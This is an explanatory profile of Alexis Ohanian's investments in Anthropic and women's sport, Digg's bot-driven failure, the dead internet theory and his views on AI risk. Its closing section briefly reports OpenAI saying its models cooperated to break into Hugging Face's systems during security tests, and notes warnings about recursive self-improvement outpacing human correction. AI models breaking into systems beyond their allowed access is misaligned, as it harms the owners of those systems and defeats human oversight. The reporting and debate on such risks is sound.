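Sound Ventures, a firm co-founded by the actor Ashton Kutcher, invested about $435 million in Anthropic and by November 2026 held a stake worth $7 billion, about 16 times what it paid, according to *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026). At the same rate of return, a $5 million investment would have become $80 million, more than half the size of 776's entire first fund. An investment of $100,000 would have become $1.6 million, which would barely affect 776's results. An earlier investor than Sound Ventures would probably have paid less per share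 and gained more.

### The 776 Foundation

In 2022 Ohanian launched a charity, the 776 Foundation, to support marginalised people, and promised $20 million for work on climate change through a fellowship programme. The two-year programme is for young people with an idea they want to pursue. Each fellow receives a $100,000 grant and help from the foundation's network of founders and investors. Ohanian planned a first group of 20 fellows.

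Grants to 20 people would cost $2 million, so the foundation would need ten groups of that size to spend the promised $20 million entirely on grants. Some of the money may instead go on running the programme. UTA Speakers still describes the first group in the future tense, though the same page mentions a company 776 bought in 2026. Neither UTA Speakers nor Adweek gives a total for the grants paid so far. American foundations report their grants to the tax authorities every year, so the total should be in the foundation's filings.

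## Women's sport, the TikTok bid and Digg, and his views on AI

Ohanian began investing in women's sport in 2020, as he was leaving Initialized and planning 776. Every four years the Women's World Cup drew a large American audience and major sponsors, but both disappeared afterwards, although the players were the same. He concluded that women's soccer lacked investment rather than fans, so an investor could buy in cheaply. *Skyrocketing valuations, revenues, and investments* (Lake, 2025) reports that he later described past investment in women's sport as "suppressed".

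Ohanian cited tennis as evidence that a women's sport could hold an audience all year. In an interview for Fortune's *Only social media platforms with ‘real humanity’ will survive* (2025), he argued that equal prize money had drawn Serena and Venus Williams into the game, and that their talent then made it far more popular. Serena Williams, who knew the failings of women's sport from her own playing career, tried to talk him out of investing in soccer.

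Prices have since supported him. Two earlier American women's leagues had folded, and he thinks $10 million to $15 million would probably have bought the whole National Women's Soccer League (NWSL) in 2020. At the time, a new club paid the league about $2 million to join. That fee reached $53 million in 2023, $110 million in January 2025 and $205 million in April 2026, according to Forbes' *The NWSL's Most Valuable Teams 2026* (2026). Ohanian said in October 2025 that fees had risen more than a hundredfold, but the record was then about 55 times the 2020 fee. It passed 100 times six months later.

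These prices are partly bets on the future. Lake cites a Deloitte forecast that women's sport would earn $2.35 billion in 2025, up 25% in a year but still under 3% of all sports revenue. Forbes thinks the valuations of most lower-ranked NWSL clubs have little to do with their current business. In November 2026 Gotham FC raised money at a reported valuation of $350 million, about 32 times its estimated 2025 revenue of $11 million (Gallagher, 2026, *Gotham FC raises US$100m at reported US$350m valuation*). Ohanian predicts that a women's team will be worth a billion dollars by about 2030. His own club, Angel City, is worth about nine times its revenue, and at that ratio its revenue would have to triple for its value to reach $1 billion.

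He also expects AI to make live events more popular. He made this argument about theatre and sport in December 2024, according to BroadwayWorld's *Reddit Cofounder Alexis Ohanian Predicts Surge In Theater's Popularity from AI Fatigue* (2024). A year later he told a conference in Abu Dhabi that screens would become far more addictive, which would make people want to gather in person, TIME reported. This is plausible, but he gave no figures. NWSL entry fees had already risen more than twentyfold by 2023, when AI content was only starting to spread, so something else caused the initial rise.

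### Angel City

In July 2020 the NWSL awarded a Los Angeles franchise to a group led by Ohanian, the actress Natalie Portman, the venture capitalist Kara Nortman and the entrepreneur Julie Uhrman. Their club, Angel City FC, played its first season in 2022. It has had more than 100 investors, including Serena Williams.

Ohanian has given two figures for his investment in Angel City. He told Fortune that he spent about $1 million, but Front Office Sports' *Angel City Ownership Setup Was a 'Terrible Idea'* (2025) puts the amount at about $5 million. The $1 million may be only his first payment, and the $5 million fits better with Baxter's finding in *Amid board squabbles, Angel City seeking new owner for controlling stake* that Ohanian had invested far more than any other board member.

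Ohanian told Front Office Sports that he had structured Angel City like a start-up. He gave his three co-founders about 75% of the shares for free and did not ask for control of the board. Technology investors often accept a minority stake because the founders do the work, but a sports league wants one owner to answer for each club. The NWSL held Ohanian responsible for Angel City, though he had little say in how the club spent his money.

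By early 2024 Angel City's board was quarrelling over spending. One person familiar with the finances told Baxter that the managers "spend a ridiculous amount". The only owner who spoke on the record backed the board and wanted the club to spend more. The club had led the league in attendance over its first two seasons, averaging more than 19,400, yet its players lifted weights in a tent. The managers may have been wasteful or paying for growth, and Ohanian's account comes from one side of the dispute.

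Ohanian looked for a controlling investor and found Willow Bay, a journalism dean at the University of Southern California, and her husband Bob Iger, then chief executive of Disney. They paid about $87 million for at least 35% of the shares, the minimum the league requires of a controlling owner, according to Inside World Football's *Bay and Iger close Angel City deal*. They also put $50 million into the club's growth. Angel City Football Club (2024) announced the completed sale that September. The deal valued the club at $250 million, then a record for a women's team. Bay has full control of the board, according to Paul, Weiss, the law firm that advised Ohanian and 776. Ohanian kept a smaller stake and a board seat.

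Sportico's *2026 NWSL Valuations Ranking* (2026) put Angel City first in the league at $335 million in March, and Forbes estimated $340 million a month later. A later funding round valued Gotham above both figures. Field Level Media's *Angel City FC lead Sportico’s NWSL valuations at $335M* (2026) calls Angel City's valuation a solid return on a $2 million entry fee, but the fee was only a small part of what the owners spent. Ohanian's return depends on his stake, which does not seem to be public. A 5% stake, for example, would be worth $17 million on paper, a little over three times the $5 million he reportedly invested.

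### Golf, Chelsea and Athlos

Ohanian bought his next team, Los Angeles Golf Club, on different terms. He says he has board control and the "vast majority of ownership". The club plays in TGL, an indoor golf league co-founded by Tiger Woods and Rory McIlroy, and Ohanian was also an early investor in the league. He wants the players to wear microphones and taunt each other, because he thinks golf has discouraged them from showing their personalities. The price he paid for the club and its current value do not appear to be public.

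In May 2025 he bought 10% of Chelsea's women's team for £20 million and joined its board. He is again a minority owner, but this time nobody expects him to take responsibility for the club. The price valued the whole team at £200 million. Fortune (2025) gives the stake as 8%, which would value the team at £250 million.

He launched Athlos, a women's track meeting, in 2024, on the same reasoning as Angel City. Americans watch sprinters at the Olympics and then lose sight of them for four years. He offered winners $60,000, which he says was double the previous top prize in the sport. Three American gold medallists, Gabby Thomas, Sha'Carri Richardson and Tara Davis-Woodhall, own shares. He put the audience for the 2025 meeting in New York at 4 million to 4.5 million viewers, but did not say how long they watched. For 2026 he promised a full league, with three meetings and teams modelled on those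 in Formula One.

Athlos held one meeting that year. The organisers had announced events in New York and London, but they cancelled New York on 28 August, five weeks beforehand. Ohanian took responsibility. He said that asking athletes to compete in London and then travel to another final weeks later would be a "step too far", according to *Athlos cancels New York City competition set for October 2* (2026), from the running site Mile. A Minute. That is a good reason not to plan two late meetings, but it does not explain the late cancellation, because he had known the dates since May. The site could not say whether other factors contributed.

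Athlos London took place on 18 September with 42 athletes, a $1 million purse and a sold-out stadium, according to Mile. A Minute.'s *Athlos London 2026 preview* (2026). Richardson won the 100 metres in 10.80 seconds. Mile. A Minute.'s *Richardson, Thomas and Hodgkinson end the season with dominant wins at Athlos* (2026) lists individual winners but no teams. Ohanian now plans to move Athlos into the main athletics season from 2027, giving up the end-of-season slot it was designed for.

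### The TikTok bid and Digg

In March 2025 Ohanian joined an attempt to buy TikTok's American business. A 2024 law required its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the business or face a ban. Frank McCourt, a property billionaire who once owned the Los Angeles Dodgers baseball team, led "The People's Bid" through his organisation Project Liberty, and Ohanian was its adviser on social media. The bidders wanted to rebuild TikTok on technology that would give users control of their data. They were willing to do without its recommendation algorithm, which China was unlikely to let ByteDance sell. The bid failed, and in January 2026 the American business passed to a joint venture led by the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX.

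Also in March 2025, Ohanian and Kevin Rose bought Digg, the site Rose had founded in 2004. Digg ranked links by users' votes, as Reddit did, and was the larger of the two until an unpopular redesign in 2010 drove many of its users to Reddit. Ohanian told Fortune that Rose had come to him with a plan to rebuild Digg for the age of AI. Software would summarise the news and remove spam so moderators could spend their time on the community.

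The new Digg began with a test in which 67,000 invited users tried 21 broad communities on subjects such as gaming and technology. The site opened to the public on 14 January 2026 and closed two months later. The company blamed bots and also said people had stayed with the platforms they already used.

Bots are especially damaging to a site built on votes, because the ranking works only if each vote comes from a different person. If a good post on a small site gets 30 votes, someone with 50 fake accounts can put an advertisement above it and use the same accounts to vote the good post down. New accounts cost almost nothing, so the operator can replace any that the site bans, and AI can write enough plausible comments to make each one look human. A recommendation on the site can also appear in search results and in the answers of AI models, so the operator may gain far more than clicks. Ohanian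 and Huffman had used fake accounts to fill the early Reddit, but the two of them posted the links by hand.

The two reasons Digg gave for its failure, bots and the difficulty of winning users from rivals, are connected. Ohanian says Reddit has plenty of bots too, but it also has a huge number of real users, whose votes can outweigh many of the fake ones. Digg needed that many real users both to resist the bots and to give people a reason to come. The bots probably brought down a site that was already struggling, although a failed company has an interest in blaming attackers.

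Digg has since returned as an AI news aggregator, which collects stories from elsewhere and so can be useful without a large community of its own. It is unclear whether Ohanian helps run it. In November 2026 he told a *Wired* event that building social media apps was "not cool anymore", according to the magazine's report, which Slashdot quotes in *Reddit Founder Says Building Social Media Apps Is 'Not Cool Anymore'* (2026).

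### The dead internet and proof of humanity

In October 2025, three months before Digg opened to the public, Ohanian said on a podcast that "so much of the internet is now just dead". He was referring to the dead internet theory, which began as a conspiracy theory and holds that bots and automatic content now make up much of what is online. The problem he described later helped to close Digg. Rogelberg, in *Reddit cofounder Alexis Ohanian says ‘so much of the internet is dead’*, traces the theory to a 2021 forum post by a user called IlluminatiPirate. The conspiratorial version also held that an algorithm would eventually control the population, but Ohanian takes up only the part about bots and fake content.

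Rogelberg supports Ohanian with figures from two security companies. Cloudflare attributed nearly a third of internet traffic to bots, and Imperva nearly half. But traffic is a poor measure of how much content is fake, because some bots, such as those of search engines, read pages without writing anything. Ohanian's own estimates are loose, and he gave no source for them. He told Fortune that most of the engagement on most social platforms was "in some way" AI. Weeks later, in Abu Dhabi, he said that "conservatively" 20% of social media content was fake.

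His best evidence is second-hand, from company founders. In his invented example, a company that wants to promote a bread maker secretly buys the accounts of every moderator of a baking subreddit. Nobody in the group can then remove the new owner, who posts recipes that praise the product as if in passing. AI models that learn from Reddit may repeat the recommendation. The fraud he describes is specific enough that other people could look for it.

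Ohanian thinks the next successful social platforms will have to prove that their users are human, preferably without eye scans, but he admits he does not know how. One of his ideas is to build social networks around sports leagues, because someone who buys a ticket and attends the match is very likely a person. But a ticket does not prove that this person writes their own posts afterwards. A check made only when someone joins would also fail to stop the bread-maker fraud, since the moderators who sold their accounts were real people.

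Ohanian sees people retreating to group chats for now, and in November 2026 he told *Wired* that he expected "some better version of the group chat" to come next. Members of a small chat usually know one another, so a bot has trouble getting in. But a person who wants advice from thousands of strangers still needs something like Reddit, and Ohanian finds a chat of 100 people unwieldy.

He also said that the internet he grew up with, built for people, would give way to one built for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. A year earlier, he had doubted start-ups that teach agents to use screens designed for humans, because he thought it would eventually make more sense for machines to deal with each other directly. Part of this change was already affecting Reddit. Its shares had just fallen 29% in a week after it warned that Google's AI search was sending it fewer visitors.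 It had also decided to make everyone log in, partly to stop others from copying its content. Ohanian would not say whether he agreed.

### How dangerous he thinks AI is

According to *More banal than people think* (Constantin, 2026), Ohanian told the business channel CNBC on 16 September 2026 that AI's risks were "more banal than people are thinking". He complained that the industry had explained AI badly and that talk of "Terminator and Skynet" distracted from real problems. One of his examples was agent swarms, groups of AI agents that work together on a complex task.

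Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had been giving much graver warnings that month about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable ones. If each generation speeds up work on the next, people may have too little time to find and correct dangerous faults. Constantin's account of the interview includes no answer from Ohanian to this argument. Even his own example is hard to call banal, since OpenAI has said that its models worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during security tests. That incident supports his concern about swarms but also suggests that the mundane and alarming risks overlap.

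He compared AI to nuclear energy, which can do great harm but also great good if people manage it responsibly. The comparison is reasonable, but it could just as well support much stricter control of AI than exists now, because governments license and inspect nuclear plants closely. It also leaves out what the researchers fear most, which is that AI, unlike a reactor, could help design a more powerful successor.

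Some critics of the industry share Ohanian's impatience with apocalyptic talk, but for different reasons. Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that presenting AI as either apocalypse or redemption hides the harm from data centres and military AI while technology executives get rich. Ohanian worries that apocalyptic talk will obscure AI's benefits as well as its practical risks.

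He is hopeful about those benefits, especially in medicine, and told *Wired* he was excited to see breakthroughs there. He has also predicted that AI will create new jobs, according to dig.watch's *Ohanian predicts AI-driven jobs growth despite economic jitters*. He offered little evidence for these forecasts, but he could draw on his experience as an investor when he told Fortune that AI lets founders start software companies more cheaply and earn revenue sooner. At the *Wired* event he acknowledged "a very real chance" that AI could cause a lot of harm, a more cautious view than he gave CNBC two months earlier.

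Ohanian was an early investor in Anthropic, so he stands to gain if the public and governments stay calm about AI. That is a reason to ask for more evidence when he plays down the risks, but it does not make him wrong. Some of the researchers who gave the warnings that September work for Anthropic, and many probably own shares in it too.
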